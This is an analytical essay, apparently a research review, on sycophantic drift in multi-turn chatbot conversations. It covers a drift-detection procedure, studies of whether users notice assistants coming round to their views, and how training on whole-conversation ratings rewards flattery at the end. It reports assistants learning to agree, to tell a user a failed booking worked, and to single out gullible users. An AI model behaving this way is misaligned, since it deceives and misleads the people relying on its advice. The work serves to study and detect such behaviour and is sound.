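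Lu and colleagues' estimates suggest that the human-written replies improved by 0.027 points a turn while the model's stayed almost flat, although they describe the model's replies as getting worse. Their finding that the two had equal averages is also doubtful. The estimate behind it describes the gap at the start of the dialogue unless the researchers centred the turn numbers, and raters preferred the human-written reply in 20 of the 23 turns. If the estimate does describe the start, the two versions began level and then moved apart. Either way, someone with only the model's scores would have seen a nearly flat line and missed the widening gap, so a test for drift needs something to compare the conversation with.

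### A procedure for detecting drift

A developer can look for drift without asking the user anything. Before anyone reads the conversations, the developer writes a rubric for candour. For the bike shop, an 8 might go to a reply that states the gap between fifteen and forty rentals and advises against signing, a 5 to one that mentions the gap as a minor concern, and a 2 to one that leaves out the gap and recommends signing. Warmth should have its own scale. The scorer should see the conversation only up to the reply being scored, so that a bad ending can't affect the earlier scores.

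The developer then fits a line to the scores and reports its slope, the mean score and the largest one-turn fall. Short conversations give very uncertain slopes. If each score has a random error of about one point, the slope has a standard error of 0.32 with five replies, 0.11 with ten and 0.03 with 25. A fall of 0.67 a turn would be easy to detect with ten replies but barely detectable with five, so a developer with mostly short conversations would have to pool many of them.

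Next, the developer repeats the man's first question about his plan, in its original words, at the end of a copy of the finished conversation, and compares the new answer with the old one. Using a copy means the man doesn't see the test. The comparison can show that the answer changed, but not whether the change was justified. An assistant may also take a repeated question as a sign that the user disliked the first answer.

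To help settle this, the developer opens a new session with no memory of the old one, lists every relevant fact the man supplied, leaves out what he hopes to hear, and asks the same question. Comparing the three answers narrows down the explanation.

| First answer | Repeated at the end | Fresh conversation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't sign | Don't sign | Don't sign | The verdict held, though caveats may have weakened |
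| Don't sign | Sign | Don't sign | The assistant gave way, gradually or all at once |
| Don't sign | Sign | Sign | New facts justified the change |
| Sign | Sign | Don't sign | The assistant was sycophantic from the start |

Conversation B belongs in the second row, and its slope and largest one-turn fall show that the change was gradual. The version with the signed contract belongs in the third row. In the fourth row, the slope could be zero, so a search for trends would miss a case that the fresh conversation reveals.

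Because answers vary from run to run, the developer should ask the fresh question perhaps twenty times and count how often the assistant says to sign. Someone also has to check the list of facts against the transcript. If the list left out the fifteen rentals a week, the fresh assistant might also say to sign, and the drift in B would look like a justified change of mind.

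## Whether users notice that an assistant has changed

At turn 1, the assistant told the man with the bike shop not to sign, and at turn 10 it told him to sign. He could have scrolled up and seen the change. Premise 4 is that users like him don't notice such changes. If they do notice and object, their ratings could reveal drift.

To catch drift, a user has to notice both that the later replies are more agreeable than the earlier ones and that nothing he said justified the change. If he notices only that the assistant has become more agreeable, he may think he has won the argument.

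### A chatbot that came round to its users' views

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) measured both how far a chatbot's stance moved and how far people thought it had moved. Each of the 266 American participants got one of 50 contested questions, such as whether high schools should require community service, and GPT-4o took the opposite side. One group debated a standard chatbot, a second debated a chatbot that knew their background and opinions, and a control group only read a fixed statement against their view. The debates lasted at least ten minutes and five messages.

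Afterwards, participants restated their opinions and the model rated its own position on the same scale. The researchers compressed the scale to five points, so the widest possible gap between the two was 4. The average gap shrank from 3.46 to 1.71 in the standard group and from 3.54 to 1.65 in the personalized group. Most of this change came from the chatbots' positions, which shifted by 1.2 points in the standard group and 1.5 in the personalized group. People's opinions changed by only 0.12 and 0.18 points more than the control group's, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

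Participants also rated how close the AI's position had been to theirs at the start and at the end, from 1 (very different) to 9 (very similar). Jiang and colleagues conclude that the gap closed much more than participants perceived. But the measured gap has a range of four points and the perceived gap a range of eight, so the raw figures aren't comparable. The table converts both to a scale from 0 (as far apart as possible) to 100 (full agreement).

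| Group | Measured, start | Measured, end | Change | Perceived, start | Perceived, end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (fixed text) | 15 | 14 | −1 | 19 | 32 | +13 |
| Standard chatbot | 13 | 57 | +44 | 32 | 74 | +42 |
| Personalized chatbot | 12 | 59 | +47 | 24 | 73 | +49 |

On this scale, people who chatted reported almost exactly the change that the researchers measured. Their reports fall short of it only after the control group's 13 points are subtracted. That correction is reasonable, because the control group read a text that never changed and still reported that the AI had moved closer, probably because being asked about a start and an end suggests that something happened in between. With the correction, people perceived about two-thirds of the change in the standard group and three-quarters in the personalized group. Calling the perceived change "much smaller" looks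 overstated with or without the correction.

The standard group's error seems to come mostly from how people remembered the beginning. They put the AI's starting position at 32, while the control group put an equally hostile text at 19. If they had remembered the start as the control group did, their corrected estimate of the change would have been 42 points, close to the measured one. The same difference was smaller in the personalized group and could be due to chance. The higher starting score may not be a memory error, because the chatbots changed position most often in the early turns, and someone who took "initial stance" to mean the first few replies would correctly remember a milder opponent.

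The measured change is uncertain. GPT-4o rated its own final position, and its ratings matched the majority verdict of two people and another model in only 66% of the 50 cases checked. Its instructions also allowed it to change its stance in response to compelling points, so not all of the movement was sycophancy. Group averages can't show whether the people whose chatbot moved furthest also reported the most movement.

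Even so, this is poor evidence that users don't notice change. When Jiang and colleagues asked participants how sycophantic, or overly agreeable, the AI had been, the average answers were 4.6 and 4.4 on a nine-point scale, slightly below the midpoint. Participants had just watched an AI that disagreed with them move a long way towards their view, but on average they did not find it especially sycophantic. Many presumably thought they had persuaded it, which isn't unreasonable for a question with no right answer.

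A user can't easily tell whether a chatbot conceded because the user's argument was good. The chatbots shifted toward the user's view after 41% of the messages that reasoned step by step and 40% of those that appealed to emotion, so the quality of the argument may have had little to do with the shifts. However, a language model had labelled the messages, and in a checked sample about half of the strategies it found in users' messages weren't there. Errors that common could hide a real difference between the two kinds of message.

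### Telling two assistants apart

The users in that study knew the chatbot's starting position and their own. Sycophancy is harder to see when a user doesn't know the right answer. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two faulty prediction models. Each student used a more sycophantic chatbot for one model and a less sycophantic one for the other. When a student's question contained a misconception, the more sycophantic chatbot tended to confirm it, while the other tended to correct it.

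Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the model's accuracy score with the less sycophantic chatbot, compared with 5% with the more sycophantic one. Yet in interviews afterwards, 12 of the 24 students said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots. Another five mentioned only differences unrelated to sycophancy, such as formatting or the depth of the explanations. The other seven described a difference related to sycophancy, for example that one chatbot "just validated my ideas". The researchers' headline figure of 71% who failed to notice includes both the students who noticed no difference and those who mentioned only unrelated ones.

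Students did not rate the two chatbots significantly differently for helpfulness, reliability or enjoyment, though with 24 people the study could have missed a small difference. They noticed some effects of the difference in sycophancy, even where they did not notice the sycophancy itself. They rated the less sycophantic chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas and thought it had helped them improve the model more.

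Several students who sensed that one session had gone worse blamed themselves. One thought they had asked uninformed questions. Another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions. A user who reasons like this has no reason to lower the rating. Students who knew about sycophancy could still miss it. Of the twelve who noticed no difference, six told the interviewers about chatbots they had used outside the study that had contradicted themselves in order to agree.

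Comparing the two chatbots was difficult partly because they worked on different problems, so a student could easily blame a worse session on a harder task. This difficulty doesn't apply to drift. In the bike-shop conversation the subject never changes, so the man could compare two answers to nearly the same question.

Outside readers are much better at noticing sycophancy. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a questionnaire of eight statements about a chatbot, such as "Showed excessive flattery", covering uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. In one study, 291 people each read a conversation with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed either to agree and flatter or to challenge the user. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average sycophancy score was 4.09 for the flattering chatbot and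 2.70 for the challenging one, a difference of 2.32 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of a flattering conversation would give a higher score than a randomly chosen reader of a challenging one about 95% of the time. In a second study, with 295 people and different conversations, the difference was 1.57 standard deviations, which lowers that figure to about 87%.

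These differences are very large, but they come from an easier test than premise 4 requires. The raters had not been flattered themselves, had no stake in the outcome, and knew as they read each transcript that they would be judging the chatbot's behaviour. The two chatbots were near opposites. Each rater saw only one of them and judged the conversation as a whole, so nobody had to say whether the chatbot had become more sycophantic by the end. The results show that people recognize clear sycophancy when asked about it, but not how many users would notice a gradual increase in their own conversation.

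The same data also suggest that people can notice sycophancy without objecting to it. Readers detected uncritical agreement almost as easily as sycophancy overall, with a difference of 2.17 standard deviations between the two chatbots in the first study. But their scores for uncritical agreement were almost uncorrelated with how much they trusted the chatbot (−.01 and .02 in the two studies) or wanted to use it (.01 and .07). Higher scores for obsequiousness, however, were correlated with lower trust (−.26 and −.34) and less interest in using the chatbot (−.18 and −.23).

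If users react as these readers did, their opinion of a drifting assistant depends heavily on how it drifts. For most of the bike-shop conversation, the assistant drifts into uncritical agreement by dropping its objection to the lease. The man could notice this and think no worse of the assistant. Only the praise in turn 9 is the kind of behaviour that tends to put readers off.

Some users notice sycophancy without a researcher's help. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* collects the methods that people describe on Reddit. They watch for superlative praise and ingratiating closing remarks, or check the answer against what they already know. They also give the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, consult a search engine or a book, pretend to be someone else, or reframe the question to see whether the answer reverses. In the published version, *LLM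 Sycophancy*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) divide users' experience into observing the behaviour, detecting that it is sycophancy, and responding to it.

People who post about sycophancy have already noticed it, so their posts can't show what share of users do, but they do show how these users detect it. Most of their methods rely on something outside the conversation, such as another model, another session or the user's own expertise. Some users also compared versions of ChatGPT and complained that later ones had become too agreeable, but a new version changes all at once rather than gradually. None of the methods described compares the first and last replies of a single conversation.

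Watching for effusive wording can also mislead users. Conversation B contains hardly any until turn 9, and by then the warning has almost disappeared. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that an assistant may have an accommodating manner while advancing positions the user disagrees with, so that the user doesn't recognize the influence.

### Why a slow change is easy to miss

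Psychologists have several explanations for why people misjudge change, though most of the evidence predates chatbots. One is that people partly infer their past views from their present ones. Goethals and Reckman (1973), in *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes*, asked high-school students for their opinions on school busing, then had them discuss it with a fellow student, secretly working for the researchers, who argued persuasively for the other side. Students whose opinions shifted tended to remember their original opinion as closer to the new one than it had been.

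Ross (1989), in *Relation of Implicit Theories to the Construction of Personal Histories*, proposes more generally that people recall the past by starting from the present and asking whether they have any reason to think things were different. If they see none, they remember the past as too similar to the present. If they expect a change, for instance because they have just taken a course meant to help them, they may remember one that never happened.

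Both errors could explain parts of the results from the debates. The standard chatbot moved toward users' positions, and users remembered it as having started closer to them than it did. People in the control group reported a change when asked a question that implied one. But Goethals and Reckman studied memories of one's own opinions, and users may remember someone else's position differently, especially if it annoyed them.

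Medicine has a similar problem when patients rate how much their health has changed. The true change is the later health score minus the earlier one. If scores vary equally between patients before and after treatment, an accurate rating of change should correlate equally strongly with both, negatively with the earlier score and positively with the later. In *A Critical Look at Transition Ratings* (2002), Guyatt and colleagues showed that patients' ratings of change can instead reflect their present health and depend too little on their earlier health.

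A survey question such as "Did the assistant become more agreeable as you talked?" won't reliably help developers detect drift if users answer by recalling the last few replies. Such users will correctly say yes about conversation B, but they will also say yes about an assistant that flattered them equally throughout. They will probably say no about conversation C, where the assistant drifted for eight turns and then corrected itself.

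Users may also be less likely to notice a change that happens in small steps. In *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked people to decide whether to approve someone else's estimates. Reviewers were more willing to accept inflated estimates when the inflation had grown gradually over many rounds than when it appeared suddenly. This is closer to using an assistant than the memory studies are, because the reviewers were judging another party's conduct as it unfolded. In conversation B, candour falls by six points overall, but never by more than one point between consecutive replies.

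Unlike all of these settings, a chat keeps a record. The students in the busing experiment had only their memories, whereas a user can reread the assistant's first answer in a few seconds. A developer can easily measure whether users scroll up before they rate. A survey could also show the first and last verdicts side by side, so that users would rely much less on memory, though they would still have to judge which verdict was right.

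### Whether the user's own yardstick moves

A user might remember the early replies perfectly and still not object, if his idea of a normal reply had changed along the way. Suppose that he expects each reply to have a candour of e, and that his expectation moves part of the way towards each new reply:

new e = old e + α × (candour of the reply − old e)

Here α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0, his expectation never changes, and if it is 1, he compares each reply only with the one before. Suppose also that he objects when a reply is at least two points below what he expected.

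In conversation B, he begins by expecting 8. If α is 0, he objects in turn 5, when candour drops to 6, and by turn 10 the shortfall is six points. If α is 0.25, he objects in turn 6. If α is 0.5, he never objects, because the largest shortfall is only 1.9 points, in turn 10. An assistant that stayed at 8 for six turns and then dropped to 3 would immediately fall five points short of his expectation, whatever α is. Slow drift therefore goes unnoticed only if his expectation falls fast enough to keep up with it, and research on the psychology of gradual change doesn't establish how fast expectations adjust.

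Users also judge replies by their own opinions, which may shift too. In the debates run by Jiang and colleagues, people's opinions hardly changed, but the chatbot was arguing against what they already thought. A sycophantic assistant pushes users further in the direction they already lean, so they have less reason to resist. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to a sycophantic assistant ended up more convinced they were in the right than people who talked to a disapproving one, though the experiment had no neutral group for comparison.

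Bo and colleagues had students rate twelve statements about the faulty model from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true), before and after using each chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot significantly improved beliefs that had been wrong at the start, while the more sycophantic one did not significantly change them. So the more sycophantic chatbot seems to have left the students' standard of judgment uncorrected rather than changed it.

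That may also be the better description of the bike-shop conversation. The man hoped from the beginning that the shop would work, and the assistant challenged that hope in its early replies. Once it stopped, he could go back to judging its advice by what he had believed all along. So he could like turn 10 better than turn 1 without having lowered his standards. But none of these experiments measured what users regard as a frank reply, so the value of α for a real user is unknown.

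### What happens when users are told

A warning might help if people notice an assistant shifting toward their view but don't consider that a fault. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026). They had 2,610 people each discuss a real conflict in their lives for eight turns with the same version of GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Only the banner above the chat differed. One group saw no banner, and a second saw a notice that the chatbot was an AI. A third also read that it might agree with them and validate them even when they were wrong. A fourth read all of that, plus a statement that such behaviour had been shown to harm relationships and well-being.

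The plain AI notice made no detectable difference. The table shows the effects of the two fuller warnings compared with no banner, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Warning about sycophancy | Warning about sycophancy and its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
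| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Ibrahim and colleagues interpret this as a gap between how people perceive a sycophantic assistant and how much it influences them. The first four rows show that warnings affect perception, but the contrast with the last two rows is less certain than the paper's title suggests. People's belief that they were right dropped by 0.09, which isn't much less than the 0.11 drop in perceived objectivity, even though only the second drop is statistically significant.

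The researchers had also decided in advance to count a confidence interval as evidence of no meaningful effect if it excluded any improvement of 0.15 or more. For the belief that one was in the right, the intervals for the two warnings included improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20. For willingness to repair the relationship, the first warning's interval extended to 0.17. Only the second warning's effect on repair, with an upper limit of 0.09, met the criterion. It is fair to say that the warnings did little to protect people, but not that they changed perception and had no effect at all on influence.

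The experiment doesn't show whether warned users were better at noticing sycophancy, because no group talked to a frank chatbot. People who read that a chatbot may be biased might rate it as less objective without noticing anything in its replies. A better test would show the same warning to users of a sycophantic chatbot and users of a frank one. If the warning lowered ratings of both equally, it would have made users more suspicious but no better at noticing sycophancy.

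The warnings also barely changed how understood, validated and cared for people felt, compared with those who saw no banner. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work through such feelings, while a warning affects people's deliberate assessment of the chatbot. If so, a warning would also have a limited effect on star ratings. The fuller of the two warnings, which users could see throughout the conversation, lowered their ratings of response quality by 0.14 standard deviations. That is about a seventh of a star if star ratings have a standard deviation of about one star.

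## What a reward model learns from one rating per conversation

Ratings that miss drift can mislead a developer who only reads them. Premise 5 is that when a developer also trains on the ratings, a reward model fitted to them passes their faults on to the next assistant. This requires the reward model to learn how users rate, and training to follow its scores closely enough that other rewards don't cancel the effect.

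### Preferences between whole conversations

The first section's formula for choosing between two replies, called the Bradley-Terry model, also works for two whole conversations that begin with the same request. If R_B and R_A are the rewards of conversations B and A, then:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_B − R_A))

Suppose one rating point equals one unit of reward. Users who accurately average their pleasure give 6.4 to the drifting conversation B, 6.0 to the steady conversation A and 5.3 to the late correction C. Users who follow the peak-end rule give the same conversations 9, 6 and 3. The table shows how often each kind of user would prefer one conversation to another.

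| Comparison | Averaging users | Peak-end users |
|---|---|---|
| B preferred to A | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| B preferred to C | 0.75 | 0.998 |
| A preferred to C | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Both kinds of user rank the conversations in the same order, so a reward model fitted to either would give its highest score to the conversation in which the assistant told the man to sign. But averaging users would choose B over A in only 60 of every 100 comparisons, and peak-end users in 95. These figures depend on the assumed scale. If users chose less consistently, so that two rating points equaled one unit of reward, the figures would fall to 55 and 82.

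### When it pays to flatter

Suppose the assistant in A makes its last reply much warmer, raising that reply's pleasure score from 6 to 9. The average rises by 0.3 and the peak-end score by 3. The same increase in turn 5 would also add 0.3 to the average, but only 1.5 to the peak-end score, because it would raise only the peak.

Late corrections lower the rating under both rules. After turn 8 of the bike-shop conversation, the assistant can go on encouraging the man, as in B, or admit its mistake, as in C. Admitting it lowers the rating by 1.1 points with averaging users and by 6 with peak-end users. An early warning can lower the rating much less. Even a warning that scored 2 in turn 1 would leave the peak-end rating unchanged if turn 10 still scored 9, since 9 is further from neutral than 2.

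Extra sycophancy in the middle doesn't lower the score either. If the man stayed for thirty more turns of encouragement between turns 8 and 9, each scoring 7, the peak-end score would still be 9, and the average would rise from 6.4 to about 6.9.

The two rules reward flattery at different times. One assistant might stay frank for nine turns, scoring 5 for pleasure on each, then give its blessing in the tenth and score 9. Another might flatter moderately throughout and score 7 every time. Averaging users would prefer the steady flatterer with a probability of 0.83 (7 against 5.4), while peak-end users would prefer the late one with a probability of 0.88 (9 against 7). Training would therefore encourage constant sycophancy if ratings averaged pleasure over the conversation, and sycophancy at the end if they followed the peak-end rule. In practice, a sudden blessing might not please a man who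 had just heard nine objections, so the assistant might have to soften first, which would look more like B.

An assistant could also earn a better rating by changing the user. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers training on a single thumbs up or down for the whole conversation, given at the end. The user then judges every turn from his final state of mind. By turn 10 the man believes in his shop, and he may now find the warning in turn 1 needlessly gloomy. Training can therefore favour replies that win him over, even if he remembers every turn and weights them all equally.

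### Which reply gets the credit

A rating of 9 doesn't show which of the ten replies led to it. Developers call this the credit assignment problem. The simplest solution is to spread the rating evenly, giving 0.9 to each reply. The frank first reply about the forty rentals then gets as much credit as the last one, which told the man to sign.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, similarly gives every turn in a conversation the same credit. It generates several conversations from one starting point and compares each one's reward with the group's average. *EIBench* (2026), a test of how well assistants handle upset users, objects that a conversation may contain both helpful and harmful turns, which the final reward can't distinguish.

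Spreading a rating evenly over all turns does less damage when a group contains different continuations of the same opening. If A, B and C get peak-end ratings of 6, 9 and 3, the average is 6, so every turn in B gets +3 and every turn in C gets −3. The first eight replies are identical in B and C, so their credits cancel out, and training rewards the flattery in B's last two turns and penalises the correction in C's. The preference for flattery comes from the ratings. Crude credit assignment makes training slow and noisy but doesn't favour flattery by itself. But real users have each conversation only once, so a developer who trains on their ratings needs a great many conversations before such differences show.

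A developer can instead score every turn. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) proposes a version of GRPO that compares each turn's score with the average score of the conversations in the group. A turn gets positive credit if it scores above that average and negative credit if it scores below, while the average credit for each conversation stays the same. The table applies this method to the invented conversations, first with pleasure scores and then with candour scores. The table omits the method's final step, which rescales all the credits in a group.

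| Reply | One peak-end rating, spread evenly | Pleasure score for each turn | Candour score for each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, turn 1 (frank warning) | +3.0 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| B, turn 10 ("sign") | +3.0 | +3.1 | −4.7 |
| C, turn 9 (correction) | −3.0 | −3.9 | +1.3 |

Finer credit makes training better at producing whatever the scores measure. With pleasure scores, B's frank warning loses credit it had received by accident under the single rating, and C's correction loses more than before. Only the candour scores reward both. The extra reward in *EIBench* resembles the pleasure column, since it favours turns that leave a simulated user less upset or more willing to engage, whatever the final outcome. That is a sensible aim when someone is distressed, but in the bike-shop conversation it would count against turn 9.

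### Why a peak-end rating is not a simple sum

Some researchers infer a reward for each turn from the single rating. *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (2024) fits a model whose rewards for the turns sum as closely as possible to that rating. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) has a language model read the transcript and divide the rating among the turns.

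Adding up a reward for each reply works for users who average their scores across replies, at least if all conversations have the same length, because each reply then contributes a fixed share of the rating. It doesn't work for users who follow the peak-end rule. If the score for turn 5 of conversation A rises from 6 to 9, the peak-end rating rises from 6 to 7.5. If the score for turn 6 then rises to 9, the rating stays at 7.5, because the peak is already 9. No fixed reward for a reply that scores 9 can produce both results. A reply's contribution also depends on whether the user writes again, because only the last reply counts as the ending.

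Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, handle such cases by adding a memory to the reward model. In simplified notation:

rating = Σ r(replyₜ, hₜ), where hₜ = δ(hₜ₋₁, replyₜ)

Here hₜ is a hidden state that carries information from earlier turns, δ is the rule for updating it, and r is the reward for a turn given that state. For a peak-end user, the hidden state would have to hold the most extreme score so far and the latest score. The reward for each turn is then the change it makes to the peak-end rating, calculated as if the conversation had ended at that turn.

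| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (drifting) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| C (late correction) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −5 | 1 | 3 |

Early and colleagues tested their models on five simulated control tasks. In one, an agent earned a reward for reaching a treasure only if it had already collected a key, and its current position didn't show whether it had. On that task, a reward model without memory predicted total rewards with a mean squared error of 7.8, while three models with memory had errors of 0.5 or less. A program supplied all the ratings, and none of the tasks involved the peak-end rule. However, the paper suggests using the method on customers' star ratings for a holiday-planning agent, to account for biases such as the peak-end rule.

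A model of this kind would learn the rater's rule without correcting its bias. In the table, the model identifies the correction in turn 9 and subtracts five points for it. Early and colleagues make the same point about the holiday planner, which could use what it had learned to focus on the key moments and earn more stars. They leave open whether an agent should maximize ratings with the bias included or removed.

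Removing the peak-end weighting would require information that the ratings don't contain. As Early and colleagues point out, the mathematics is the same whether the hidden state lies in the rater's mind or in the situation. A model could learn that endings count for more, but not whether the man misremembered the conversation or sensibly gave extra weight to the turn in which he got his answer. Even if a developer removed the weighting, B would still come first.

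### Judging whole conversations or single turns

There is still a good argument for training on whole conversations. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) point out that a reply's quality can depend on what follows. A seller's high opening price may look like a mistake on its own but be part of a good negotiation. A clarifying question may look worse than a direct answer until the user supplies the missing detail. They therefore collected preferences between pairs of complete conversations and developed methods for training on those preferences.

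In the main test, one small language model taught a topic to another, which played a student with its own preferred way of learning. Gemini Ultra, a much larger model, chose the better of two lessons. For comparison, the researchers trained other teachers on preferences between single replies. When both teachers had about 3 billion parameters and were trained through a reward model, Gemini Ultra preferred the one trained on whole conversations 82% of the time. With about 770 million parameters, it did so only 55% of the time. A second method did better still by learning from preferences without a reward model.

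No person rated these lessons, and the same model supplied the preferences and judged the results. The experiment shows that whole-conversation feedback can effectively teach an assistant what a judge likes. Whether that helps users depends on the judge. A judge can see from a finished lesson whether the student seemed to follow it, but can't tell from the bike-shop conversation what happens to the shop, which is why some people propose training on ratings given in hindsight.

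Later methods also train on whole conversations. A 2025 survey, *Beyond Single-Turn*, lists several that adapt techniques for learning directly from preferences. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) trains a customer-service agent partly on a satisfaction score that a simulated customer gives at the end. The score depends on whether the agent solved the problem and on the customer's final emotional state, so the reward emphasizes the end of the conversation regardless of what real customers remember.

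*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, from May 2026, argues for judging single turns because a score for a whole conversation can dilute the few turns that matter most and can't show which reply satisfied the user. Its data are 6,474 replies that 90 users rated one at a time. Even when its AI judge had a user's past ratings, the judge's scores had a correlation of only .36 with the user's. A reward model for single turns would also have to predict users' ratings, and would probably miss much of what users thought.

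Some developers use both kinds of signal. The service agent also gets a score for each turn from a model that checks the turn against written principles, such as those on empathy and company rules. *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) trains sales agents on a reward for the whole session and on rules for each turn about repetition, length and tone. These turn-level scores don't come from users, so a developer could use the same arrangement to reward candour. Checking each turn against a principle such as "keep mentioning a serious risk until the user has dealt with it" would have caught the problem in B by turn 8, when the assistant had cut its mention of the gap in rentals to half a sentence.

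### How training amplifies a preference for agreement

A reward model that slightly favours agreement can produce an assistant that agrees a great deal more. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They start from a standard description of training, in which the developer raises the reward while keeping the assistant close to its earlier behaviour. The ideal result is:

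new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

The number β measures how hard the developer trains for reward. The same formula applies to whole conversations. Suppose an assistant produces A, B and C equally often before training, and β is 1.

| Conversation | Before training | After training on averaged ratings | After training on peak-end ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (steady) | 33% | 33% | 5% |
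| B (drifting) | 33% | 50% | 95% |
| C (late correction) | 33% | 17% | 0.2% |

Even a small preference for B can have a large effect if the developer trains hard. With averaged ratings, raising β to 7.5 would favour B over A as strongly as peak-end ratings do in the table. The difference between the two columns also shrinks if the training method rescales rewards. GRPO usually divides the credits by the spread of rewards within the group, which would give B +1.1 with averaged ratings and +1.2 with peak-end ratings. The peak-end rule may therefore affect when in the conversation the assistant learns to be sycophantic more than how fast sycophancy grows.

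Shapira and colleagues consider prompts in which a user states or implies something false. Light training makes the assistant more sycophantic if replies that agree with the falsehood get a higher reward, on average, than replies that correct it. This reward gap depends on the average log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that raters choose the agreeing reply), so a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs of replies, and 1% of the time in the tenth. They choose agreement in 54% of all cases, but the average log-odds is slightly negative, so light training would reduce sycophancy.

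Heavy training can reverse the result, because a few of the assistant's agreeing replies with very high rewards may come to dominate its output. But if the assistant always corrected a certain falsehood before training, there are no agreeing replies to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it for each question, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement got the higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts. They then had an assistant write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the result more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

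These reward models favoured correction on most prompts, and training on such a mixture of prompts could raise or lower overall sycophancy. The one assistant that Shapira and colleagues compared before and after reinforcement learning became more sycophantic. Their theory assumes unlimited data and training that reaches its exact optimum.

Shapira and colleagues' experiment used scores for single replies. They suspect, but haven't tested, that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because that person may share the mistake. This conjecture is directly relevant to end-of-chat surveys, where the user who wrote the prompts also rates the whole conversation.

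### Training on users' reactions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a ticket booking failed with an error that the user did not see. Simulated users tended to react badly when told, and the assistant learned to say that the booking had worked. In another setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

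The researchers designed the simulated users to reward such replies, so the result shows what training on bad feedback does, not how common bad feedback is. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were gullible, the assistant learned to recognize them from their background and behaved well only with the rest. The trained models often did no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy. A developer who looked only at average behaviour could therefore miss the problem. The conversations lasted one or two exchanges, too short to test for drift.

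The best evidence from real users is Meta's experiment with heart reactions. Han and colleagues trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in the weight given to the predicted chance of a heart, then ran each version on at least a million user prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.72% | – |
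| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Hearts were rare, so the 28% increase raised them from about 10 to 13 per 10,000 replies. Even so, across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score had a correlation of .95 with changes in how often users gave hearts. But the model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. It had learned to predict users' reactions, including ones that had little to do with good advice.

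The extra goodbyes are the closest public evidence of an assistant learning to produce a pleasing ending. Users often gave a heart as they closed a conversation, and replies that contained "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The two versions trained on hearts said goodbye more often and asked about half as many closing questions such as "How can I help you further?" The version that gave hearts more weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

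Each heart belonged to a single reply, and the assistant learned to imitate the kind of reply that attracts hearts, so memory needn't have played any part in this. The experiment shows that a reward model can pick up when people give feedback and turn that into a habit in the assistant. The developer's choice of weights made a large difference, since the version with the lower weight got more hearts without the repeated farewells. The experiment doesn't show that users who rate whole conversations would teach the assistant the same thing, or that sycophancy increased. The replies became more cheerful, which isn't the same as sycophancy, and the largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual company.

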